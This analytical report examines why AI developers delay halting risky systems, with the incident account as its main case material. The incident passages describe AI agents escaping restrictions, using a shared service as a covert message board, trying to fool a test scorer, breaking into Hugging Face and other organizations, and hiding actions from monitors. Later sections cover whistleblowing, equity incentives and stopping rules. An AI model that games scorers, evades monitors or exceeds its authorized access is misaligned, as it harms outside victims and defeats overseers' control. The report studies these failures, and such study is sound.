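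| **OpenAI: agents' message board and internet access** | May 2026 | About 26 May | 5 July | A shared software service, and cyber evaluations until 7 July | Unknown | On-call staff advised against stopping on 27 June; otherwise unknown |
| **OpenAI: attack on Hugging Face** | 8 July 2026 | 19 July | 19 July | The evaluation, then a family of research models by 29 July | Customer products | Incident responders made the first stop; otherwise unknown |
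| **OpenAI: training pause announced on 18 August** | The July attack; unknown for the Astra model's cyber skills | 20 July for the attack; by 7 August for Astra | Between 20 July and 18 August 2026 | Some training for two weeks; the largest planned run until 28 August | Smaller training runs, some evaluations, customer products | Unknown |
| **OpenAI: Medicare portal** | June 2026 | Unknown | Told the Australian government in September | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
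| **OpenAI: September escape** | 20 September 2026 | Apparently the same day | 20 September; wider pause announced on 25 September | Training and evaluation of the most capable models until 1 October | Less capable models, by implication | Unknown |
| **OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra** | Unknown | Unknown | September 2026 | The planned October release | The earlier GPT-6 Astra | Unknown |
| **Anthropic: cyber evaluations** | April 2026 | Unknown | By 31 August 2026 | External cyber evaluations; riskier training environments for several weeks | Unknown | Unknown |

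The last column is nearly empty because OpenAI usually writes that "we" paused or restored something. Without names or roles, outsiders can't compare what the decision-maker and the company each stood to lose, which they would need to do to identify an agency problem.

### An update that testers doubted

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), automated evaluations had looked good and a small trial had suggested users liked the update. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and later called that decision wrong.

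OpenAI had no test for flattery at the time, so the testers had only an impression to set against favourable figures. In terms of the shutdown rule, the company had measured the gain G but not the harm H. Someone who compares a measured gain with an unmeasured harm will tend to go ahead, even with no personal stake in the release.

OpenAI completed the release on a Friday, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. This was a quick withdrawal of a very widely used product. It was also easy, because users were complaining openly and OpenAI could return to a working version rather than take ChatGPT offline.

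### Restricting a long-horizon model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. During limited use by staff, the model got around restrictions that earlier models had accepted. In one case, although instructed to post its results only on the company's internal chat, it spent an hour finding a way to publish them on a public website. OpenAI paused internal access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored access for a limited group.

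Nobody outside the company is known to have asked for this pause, and it set the company back by delaying its use of a capable research tool. The pause is therefore clearer evidence for the argument from self-interest than the halts that followed a scandal. But the people who decided on it probably had little to lose personally, since it was quiet and reversible and affected no customers. The studies of cautious managers suggest that halts come easily under these conditions. OpenAI also chose to publish the episode as an example of its safeguards working, and did not say when the first sign of trouble appeared or when the pause began, so the speed of the response is unknown.

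Limited access had been back for several weeks when the account appeared on 20 July 2026, so at least some people at OpenAI had decided by about the end of June that a persistent model escaping its restrictions was serious enough to justify a halt. Similar behaviour was going on in another part of the company without a halt.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can turn known software flaws into working attacks, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The agents used a shared software service to exchange messages and reach the internet, and many of them then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

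Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined records of the attack for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. They found that about 1,200 agents had joined the message board and about 700 of those had taken part in the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

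OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives a timeline that makes it possible to measure how long each warning took to produce a stop.

| Warning | Response | Time until the next stop |
|---|---|---|
| **About 26 May:** an internal team saw an agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | No stop on record | About 40 days |
| **27 June:** a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop | 8 days |
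| **5 July:** an alert after heavy agent activity had made the shared service fail | OpenAI took the service offline; cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July | The same day |
| **19 July:** a monitoring tool detected unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Responders began stopping the evaluation | 5 hours 34 minutes |

The advice of 27 June is the only recorded decision not to stop. Ignorance explains much of it, because a test of hacking skill is supposed to produce behaviour that looks like hacking. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) reports that California, which is suing OpenAI, also says the company believed the activity was part of the evaluation. However, the responders had already found that the agents were using the service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network, neither of which was part of the test.

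By a rough calculation, even a small risk of the attack would have justified stopping the evaluation. Experts estimated that OpenAI used between $4 million and $15 million of computing to investigate the attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Suppose that interrupting the evaluation for a day or two would have cost $200,000, an invented figure. Stopping would then have been worthwhile if it removed a 5% chance of a $4 million investigation or a 1.3% chance of a $15 million one, before counting any harm to Hugging Face or to OpenAI's reputation. The on-call staff had no such figures. They also had little to gain from correctly deciding to stop, because nobody would have seen the attack they prevented.

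Warnings also failed to reach the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. One team had seen the message board in May and responders had identified it in June, but according to OpenAI, those leaders did not know about it in early July or understand why the agents' communication mattered. Staff at General Motors had likewise failed to put together what they knew. OpenAI now plans to "clarify decision rights" over pausing or ending an activity, which suggests those rights were unclear before, although companies often make such plans after any serious incident.

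The delay also made the problem worse. The research model responsible for most of the attack was in training during the weeks when its agents could use the message board. In July, after OpenAI had closed that board, agents running this model found a new way to set one up.

OpenAI did not end the attack. Activity fell sharply after 12 July, when many agents' runs finished for reasons that Wijk and colleagues couldn't determine. Hugging Face had meanwhile detected and removed the intruders, and it announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data had been affected. That inquiry is hard to explain unless the people who made it did not know where the attack had come from.

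The alert that finally led to a stop concerned OpenAI's own systems and had no obvious connection with Hugging Face. The earlier stop, on 5 July, also followed damage to a service that OpenAI relied on. In both cases OpenAI acted within a day once its own operations were affected, but it had gone weeks without ordering a stop despite signs that agents were reaching the outside world. An operator that responds to harm to itself would be expected to act this way. But OpenAI also had better evidence by then, and its monitoring could detect trouble more easily inside its own network than on someone else's, so the difference need not reflect anyone's priorities.

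Even on 19 July, OpenAI did not stop the agents immediately, though it was in its own interest to do so. In the five and a half hours before responders acted, the agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored passwords and keys and took control of one of its machines. Responders first had to trace the alert to the evaluation. Knight Capital took 45 minutes to stop its trading system for a similar reason.

After 20 July, OpenAI acted much more broadly. It blocked ExploitGym entirely, shut down the workloads of the research models involved by 23 July, and stopped all training of the main model and its derivatives on 25 July. It found and shut down one more version on 29 July. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the new controls slowed its research and that it was regularly briefing a safety committee of the board of the foundation that oversees the company. This doesn't establish whether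 the committee ordered any of the halts.

The outside review cannot establish why the first warnings did not lead to a halt. OpenAI limited it to events between 26 June and 13 July and excluded its own investigation and planned reforms. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, although Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note it, nothing important to their conclusions is missing. They also say that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outside researchers in future, and that this affected some of their drafting choices. They stand by their findings, but the most important evidence about the 27 June decision still comes from OpenAI, which made the decision.

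### The August slowdown

On 7 August, OpenAI said it would slow development of Astra, its next major model, because Astra might have reached the level of hacking ability defined as critical in the company's safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that these rules, first published in 2023, required the slowdown until the right safeguards were in place. Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

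Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a wider halt. For two weeks, the company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many of Astra's training and evaluation jobs were waiting to move to more secure systems. Smaller runs and evaluations continued, as did work on customer products.

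No law required this halt. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. It estimated that its new monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați* relays a Reuters report in which one source said that about a quarter of the engineers who ran OpenAI's production systems switched to security work in August.

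OpenAI also slowed down, although its main rival, Anthropic, saw no need to. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had always promised to act if its models' abilities outpaced its safety work. If stopping is a dominant strategy, an operator should be willing to stop alone, as OpenAI was.

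This was a mild test, however. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). It released Astra on 3 September, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports. That was 27 days after it announced the slowdown. A rival can make only limited progress in four weeks, so the episode doesn't show whether OpenAI would accept a halt long enough to lose its place.

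Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time. Under Stein's model of short-termism, the coming sale would have given OpenAI's managers a reason not to stop. But investors already knew about the attack, and a visible halt could reassure them that the company had its models under control, so it is unclear whether the sale strengthened or weakened the managers' personal incentive to stop.

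### A second pause in September

OpenAI's new requirements did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, 23 days after the largest run restarted, a research model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and, on 25 September, announced a pause in training and evaluating its most advanced models.

The pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI disclosed this only on 23 October, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's figure of 11 days. California says in its lawsuit that the pause lasted only five. The two sides may be counting from different dates, since 1 October is 11 days after the escape but only six after the announcement.

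Before it resumed, OpenAI had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its restricted systems. They found several, including routes to the live internet, and the company fixed the flaws. OpenAI said none of the routes would have let an agent reach the internet easily while hiding from its monitors. Searching for new faults before ending a halt is better evidence that the halt had a serious purpose than letting it expire.

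OpenAI set the test, judged the results and decided when to restart. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, reported that their pilot review earlier in 2026 had found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them that it had since repaired every flaw affecting its product safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs. The decision to resume may have been sound, but the people who made it were also bearing the cost of the delay.

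In September OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due in October. Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) mentions reports that the company cancelled it after tests. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits.

OpenAI's decision to shelve a nearly finished model is hard to reconcile with escalation of commitment, since the company had already spent most of the money and the release was close. But the loss was limited, because customers could still use the previous Astra and OpenAI could carry most of the work into a successor. According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, the company presented GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. That was two to seven weeks after the cancelled model had been due, so the decision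 delayed OpenAI's next product by only weeks and threatened the company far less than a failed drug threatens a firm that has only one.

### What came out later

OpenAI kept discovering more of what its agents had done. Its 28 July update described four accounts on four other services that agents had used during the attack, and a few more from other evaluations. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) notes that by 26 September, the company had notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents. OpenAI still considered the attack on Hugging Face the most serious case.

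One of the later disclosures concerned Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's agents gained access to a Medicare portal in June 2026, and the company told the Australian government in September. People at OpenAI may have known in June and kept the bad news from a government that needed it, or they may have found the activity only when they later reviewed old records. In the second case, the company was slow to detect the access but not slow to report it.

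The second explanation is plausible for most of the notifications. OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of data and had warned that the review could take months. It also admitted that some models "did not have the ideal restrictions applied". If nobody reads a record of what a company's agents do, the company will discover many incidents late, whatever its managers want.

Other delays look more deliberate. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasts the victim's detailed account with the short update OpenAI had issued by late July. OpenAI's 37-page report followed on 26 August. Its investigators may have needed the time, and lawyers were closely involved. But waiting also suits managers who fear for their reputation, because they can then release an embarrassing account together with a list of completed reforms.

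On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. According to Infobae, the state alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents at least 80 times during tests but told the public about only 27. It also alleges that the company knew of at least one escape before the attack on Hugging Face and continued the tests. The state says that when Bonta demanded information on 30 September, OpenAI sent a 14-page letter about matters already public instead of the documents he requested.

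These are a plaintiff's claims, and no court has tested them. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI replied that it had investigated the attack in detail, published a report and strengthened its monitoring. OpenAI also said the suit singles out one company for a problem every major developer has. The count of 80 also depends on what the state means by losing control, which may include brief lapses that harmed nobody.

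### Other developers

Other companies' records support the claim that the problem isn't limited to OpenAI. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations, some as early as April. Google and Meta have also had incidents in their own tests.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Here too, the company stopped tests and unfinished work rather than a product with paying customers. OpenAI was therefore not entirely alone in slowing down that summer, although Anthropic had said that its most capable models needed no general pause.

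Anthropic's disclosure came nine days after OpenAI made its own incident public. If OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its records, then the first disclosure made other problems easier to find and perhaps safer to admit. The reputational models describe a motive for hiding failures, but that motive weakens once several leading developers have the same kind of failure to report.

### Restraint, private incentives or ignorance

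The halts of August and September are hard to interpret because the attack was international news by then, and even an operator that cared only about its image would have wanted to be seen stopping something. The restriction of the long-horizon model and the brief stop on 5 July are more informative because neither followed any known public criticism. They show that people at OpenAI would interrupt valuable work for internal reasons when they understood that something was wrong.

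OpenAI's choice of what to stop fits an agency problem better. It halted evaluations, research models and training runs, which only cost money at that stage, and left its products on sale. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack, was commercially available at the time. The studies of loans, factories and investment would predict a similar pattern.

Yet the same choice could have been right for the company and its customers. The agents in the attack were running without the protections OpenAI puts on its products. In the company's later tests, the settings used in ChatGPT could reduce the model's tendency to attack surrounding systems by a factor of more than 100. If that is correct, withdrawing GPT-5.6 Sol would have imposed a large loss to remove a small danger. The outside reviewers did not check OpenAI's report, so this defence relies on the company's own measurements.

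Private incentives are only one of three possible explanations for the delay in the weeks before 19 July. Staff may have stayed quiet or advised against a stop because interrupting colleagues' work would have been unpopular. They may not have understood what the messages meant. Or those who did understand may have had no clear way to reach anyone with the authority to act. OpenAI's account supports the second and third explanations. It does not address the first, but a technical report about software and procedures would not be expected to.

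Leaders had some reason to suspect their systems were weak. Five people told Reuters that worries about internal security had reached OpenAI's executives and board, according to Mediafax. Most of the concerns were about leaks of confidential information, though some were about testing tools that researchers often changed without a thorough security check. OpenAI replied that separate systems protect its most sensitive projects. Knowing that security is weak is a reason to take the first sign of a breach seriously, though it is not the same as knowing that a breach is under way.

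The case is also an imperfect test because much of the direct harm fell on outsiders. California says that the attack occupied Hugging Face's security team for two weeks, while OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, asked why the authorities had not charged OpenAI under the American law against computer intrusion. He compared the attack to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped from its creator.

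A company that does not expect to face charges or pay for the damage has little incentive to stop a risky test. California's suit addresses that problem rather than any conflict between managers and the company. The state argues that users and other platforms should not have to pay to contain such attacks.

The table lists the incidents that became public. OpenAI chose to disclose the one involving its long-horizon model, in which its safeguards eventually worked. Hugging Face announced the July attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. If the state's count is right, about two thirds of OpenAI's losses of control were still unknown to the public in November 2026. Staff may have stopped many of those immediately, in which case the company usually responded much faster than the table suggests, or they may have missed them for months.

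Internal messages from 27 June could distinguish between some of these explanations. If the on-call staff wrote that the agents' behaviour was normal for a hacking test, the delay was mainly a mistake. If they wrote that it looked dangerous but that the results were due that week, private or short-term incentives contributed. OpenAI has not published those messages, and California's lawsuit may be the most likely way for them to become public.

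## What staff at AI developers say, and what speaking up costs them

When developers describe their halts, they rarely name the people who decided or say what those people stood to lose. Employees' letters, resignations and interviews show how they see the danger, and what happened to those who spoke gives some idea of what someone might personally lose by stopping a system. But employees choose whether to speak, so their statements are a poor guide to how common a view is.

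### Pay in shares

AI developers pay many employees partly in shares. The shares usually "vest", or become the employee's own, over several years, and anyone who leaves early loses those that have not vested. A private company's shares have no public market, so employees often cannot sell their shares, even if they are worth a lot, until there is a tender offer, in which the company or outside investors buy shares from employees at a set price.

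A rising valuation makes it more expensive to leave. Suppose that two years ago an engineer received a grant of shares worth $1 million, which vests evenly over four years. Half has now vested. The engineer's possible losses depend on what has happened to the company's value since then:

| | Value unchanged | Value tripled |
|---|---|---|
| **A halt lowers the company's value by 20%** | $200,000 | $600,000 |
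| **The engineer leaves** | $500,000 | $1.5 million |
| **The engineer leaves and the company also cancels vested shares** | $1 million | $3 million |

A lower share price does not in itself create an agency problem, because the other owners lose too. Suppose a halt would cut the company's value by 20%, while carrying on has a 40% chance of later destroying three quarters of it. The expected loss from carrying on is 30%, so the owners should want the halt. An engineer with $3 million in shares should want it too, because the halt would lose them $600,000, while carrying on has an expected loss of $900,000.

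A tender offer can reverse the engineer's preference. If the engineer can sell the vested half before the danger becomes visible, carrying on puts only the other $1.5 million at risk, and the expected loss falls to $450,000. The engineer is then better off if nobody orders a halt before the sale.

The risk of dismissal is a private cost to the engineer whether or not there is a tender offer. If the engineer can't sell early, a warning that leads to a halt is worth $300,000 to them. Suppose giving the warning carries a 10% risk of dismissal, and so of losing $1.5 million in unvested shares. The expected loss is $150,000, so the engineer comes out ahead on average only if the warning has more than a 50% chance of producing a halt. At a 20% risk of dismissal, even a warning that is certain to produce a halt only breaks even. This calculation leaves out conscience, which matters a great deal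 to people who do speak up.

### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

In May 2024, it emerged that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign very broad promises not to criticize the company. According to Bullock and Arnold (2025), the terms ruled out even criticism based on public facts, and people who refused to sign stood to lose their vested shares. OpenAI was therefore threatening to take back pay that people had already earned, as in the last row of the table.

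Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, report that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's terms, although he had nearly $2 million in vested shares. After press coverage, OpenAI apologized and promised not to enforce them. His refusal shows that not everyone will stay silent for a large sum, but outsiders can't count the people who signed and kept quiet.

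The following month, 13 current and former employees of leading developers published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them withheld their names, as The Hill reported. They asked companies to make four commitments, which AI for Less Suffering summarizes:

- not to use agreements that forbid criticism of risks
- to set up an anonymous way to report concerns internally
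- to let staff raise risks with regulators and the public
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

In the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), four companies stated that they protect people who report a concern in good faith or with reasonable cause, without requiring them to be certain. But Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that OpenAI's reporting channel runs through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company. OpenAI can also dismiss most of its staff at will, and those it dismisses could lose large future payouts.

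In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections played no part. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case. The executive's coworkers can't rule out retaliation, so the dismissal may discourage them from speaking up even if OpenAI's account is true.

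### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, about a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading developers published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing the automation of AI research. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* makes clear that they were not yet asking anyone to slow down. Willison later counted 1,324 signers, up from 1,134 on the first day.

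Signing the statement carried less risk than signing the 2024 letter. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

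In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi relays Andrew Trask's estimates of how many employees signed the open letter. The staff numbers are rough figures from LinkedIn.

| | Share of staff who signed | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | 9.8% | 546 | about 5,600 |
| **OpenAI** | 3.3% | 350 | about 10,500 |
| **Google DeepMind** | 1.9% | 199 | about 10,200 |

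Anthropic's higher share may mean that its staff are more worried, perhaps because worried people choose to work there. It may also mean that employees felt safer signing after their chief executive signed.

The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list on the first day, when 267 of the 1,134 signers (24%) were anonymous. Nearly half of the 2024 signers had withheld their names. One would expect the share to fall once employers support a letter, but it is striking that so many people still hid their names. Some may have feared trouble at work, while others may only have wanted to avoid public attention.

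Many of the signers presumably own shares in their employers, so the statement is evidence against the simple theory that equity keeps staff quiet. However, one signature among more than a thousand hardly changes the chance of a slowdown, so it puts very little of the signer's wealth at risk. A slowdown that binds every company should also cost each company less than stopping alone. If a shared slowdown lowered an employer's value by 5%, and stopping alone lowered it by 20% because customers left for rivals, the engineer with $3 million in shares would lose $150,000 in the first case and $600,000 in the second.

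The signers' comments, which akrolsmir also copied, give a better reason to ask for coordination. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, thought AI could easily do as much damage to its creators as to anyone else. If a rival's system could cause the same disaster, pausing together can be worthwhile even when pausing alone is not, as in the model of Roussel and colleagues.

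Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected that the companies "could just stop". His objection is weak if the danger is a worldwide race to superintelligence, but strong if the danger comes from one company's system. OpenAI did not need an international agreement to stop the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. An employee can want governments to slow the whole industry and still say nothing when a colleague's evaluation starts to go wrong.

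Not every signer thought a halt was already necessary. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he did not consider the current pace of development dangerous, but wanted the option to slow down. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly to establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. Such common knowledge may be the statement's most useful effect inside a developer. In the smoke-filled room experiment, people took each other's calm as a sign of safety, and a public list of worried colleagues makes that mistake harder to make.

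### Those who leave and those who stay

Jacob Coxon signed the statement and resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. In his posts, he accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence at the risk of everyone's lives. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), 100 million people saw the posts.

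Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have started to vest. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation. He still held shares in OpenAI, which could lose value if the industry slowed down. His decision to leave is good evidence that he was sincere, but little evidence that he was right.

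Mills adds that other researchers who resigned over safety did so after years of work, and presumably after their shares had vested. If so, equity may delay warnings rather than prevent them, although people may also need years to become convinced of a danger. Coxon expected that pressure to race would make companies cut corners, but he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, and his testimony doesn't describe a halt that the company should have called and didn't.

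Some of those who stayed agreed with him in public. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, called Coxon correct and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, but added that current models pose no such threat. Staff who stay can therefore speak publicly, but Anthropic's leaders say similar things, and a general warning does not interrupt anyone's project.

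Other employees spoke only in private. "It's what we've all been saying," one wrote in an Anthropic group chat, as quoted in The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Six people told the newspaper that some AI workers were urging top executives to pause development until proper safeguards were in place. The executives were also weighing concerns such as planned share sales and the fear that an agreement between rivals to slow down would break antitrust law. Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals.

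The closest thing to a call for companies to stop their own systems came in November. Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that some insiders wanted new training to stop, and that employees feared their leaders would put profit before safety. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic replied that it might hold back "even when it costs us".

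Even if all these sources were employees, two dozen people would be only about 0.15% of the staff that LinkedIn lists at the two companies. A reporter who looks for worried employees will find some. The rest may be silent because they are content, afraid, or convinced that they can do more good from inside. If the most worried people resign, the remaining staff will be less likely to call for a halt.

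Anthropic had gone public by then, and its share price fell below its IPO price for the first time on the day the interviews appeared. IBTimes UK does not connect the two events. But employees of a listed company who hold its shares can see bad news change their wealth within hours.

Representative Greg Casar of Texas responded that Americans deserved to hear from these employees directly. Testimony at a hearing would be more useful than anonymous interviews because lawmakers can question witnesses and demand details. But testifying would also expose the employees to the consequences they had avoided by staying anonymous.

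### Would staff report a danger?

There is little direct evidence on this. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal to developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, draws on interviews with current and former insiders. Many did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system, and one felt uncomfortable even asking about it. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. Employees also suspected that a report would achieve nothing, which can keep someone quiet even when the personal risk is small. These interviews come from campaigners, though, and the people most willing to talk to them may trust their employers least.

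Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, describes a study in which AI workers kept safety concerns to themselves for fear of damaging their reputations. Researchers at the University of Manchester likewise concluded that workplace culture stops AI engineers from acting on ethical risks they know about, and plan a larger survey to test this. Both studies cover a much wider group than staff at the leading developers. AIWI, a non-profit that works to protect AI employees who speak up, has designed an anonymous survey for staff at six of those developers, with questions about barriers to speaking up and how companies evaluate concerns.

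Cases from other industries show the consequences more clearly. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew a random sample from public lists of well-known whistleblowers between 1978 and 2020. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and 43% to 57% suffered harm to their careers. Half first reported the problem inside their organization. At least 87% had moral reasons for speaking, and money was a motive in 27% of cases.

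These figures describe people who spoke, succeeded and became famous, so they can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary internal complaint ends badly. Beri and Baker tried to allow for this by also looking at colleagues who had stayed silent. The moral motives fit the earlier calculation, in which even a modest risk of dismissal outweighed the personal benefit of giving a warning. If speaking up rarely benefits people financially, most of those who do it will have other reasons. An operator that relies on such people to stop a harmful system depends on a minority willing to act against their own financial interest.

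### What the law protects

As of 2025, the United States had no whistleblower protections specific to AI employees, according to the Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*. General whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, but many of the dangers that worry AI staff don't involve breaking the law.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has forbidden developers of the largest models to retaliate against "covered employees" who report violations or substantial dangers to the public. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead* explains that the act also requires an anonymous reporting process. Once an employee has shown that a violation is more likely than not, the company must prove that it had independent, legitimate reasons for its actions. This could help employees who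 dispute a dismissal, because they don't have to disprove every other explanation.

But the act covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who comes across a dangerous fault while working on something else may not qualify. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the act's protection.

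A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further by also protecting former employees and contractors, and by covering reports that a company had failed to respond to a specific danger. Senator Chuck Grassley tried to speed it through the Senate in late September, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

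Whistleblower protection is uneven elsewhere. New York's attorney general has opened a confidential portal for AI workers, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*, but the state's AI safety law doesn't take effect until January 2027. In the European Union, whistleblower protection under the AI Act was due to begin in August 2026, according to the unofficial Longterm Wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protections*.

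The American measures mainly cover reports of lawbreaking and danger to the public. An employee who warns that an AI system is losing the company money or corrupting its records may be reporting neither, and so may have no special protection, even though the company has the most to gain from listening. The measures also protect employees only for reporting a danger, not for stopping a system themselves. An engineer who halts an expensive training run because of a false alarm still depends on the employer to forgive the mistake.

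## Evidence on arrangements meant to make organizations stop in time

Many organizations already have arrangements that could make them more likely to stop when they need to. Some change what a manager personally gains or loses by stopping. Others give the decision to someone less attached to the project, or let outsiders see evidence that the operator might prefer to ignore.

| Arrangement | Problem it addresses | Binding? | Best evidence |
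|---|---|---|---|
| **Stopping rules fixed in advance** | Managers grow attached to failing projects | AI developers write their own and can rewrite them | Experiments, some with senior executives |
| **Separate reviewers** | People judge their own work | Voluntary at AI developers | The same experiments, and changes of chief executive |
| **A board that can dismiss the chief executive** | Executives may put their own interests first | Yes, under company law | One dismissal at OpenAI, reversed within days |
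| **Personal liability for managers** | A fine on the firm may not affect the person who decides | On senior managers of British financial firms | Firms' own reports |
| **Controls that block trades automatically** | People react too slowly | On American brokers | Enforcement cases |
| **Evaluators inside AI developers** | The operator judges its own safety | Voluntary | Almost none about halts |

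### Stopping rules set before launch

An organization that adopts a stopping rule decides before launch what would make it withdraw a system. For example, it might agree to withdraw an automated claims system that makes four serious errors in a month. If that happens, managers can't easily argue that a project they have defended for a year deserves another chance.

Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several ways to make people respond to evidence that a project was failing. Three worked best: making bad results less threatening to the decision-maker, setting minimum targets that would force a change of policy if missed, and judging people on how they decided rather than on the outcome. The first lowers the private cost of stopping, k in the shutdown rule, much as Levitt and Snyder's payment for bad news does.

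*Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, a 1997 study, tested five remedies for senior executives' tendency to stay committed to failing new products. Better information helped little, and so did rules that the executives set for themselves at launch. The most effective remedies were a rule that someone else had set in advance and having a new person decide whether to stop or continue. An outside rule reduced the executives' distortion of results to make the launch look more successful than it was. The executives' careers did not depend on their answers, so the same rule might meet more resistance in a real firm.

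Executives' own rules may have failed partly because a good rule is hard to write. Suppose a safe system averages one serious error a month, a dangerous one averages four, and errors occur independently. A rule to stop after four errors in a month would catch 57% of dangerous systems in the first month and wrongly stop 2% of safe ones. Lowering the limit to three would catch 76% but wrongly stop 8%. An organization that doesn't know these error rates before launch can't tell which limit is better.

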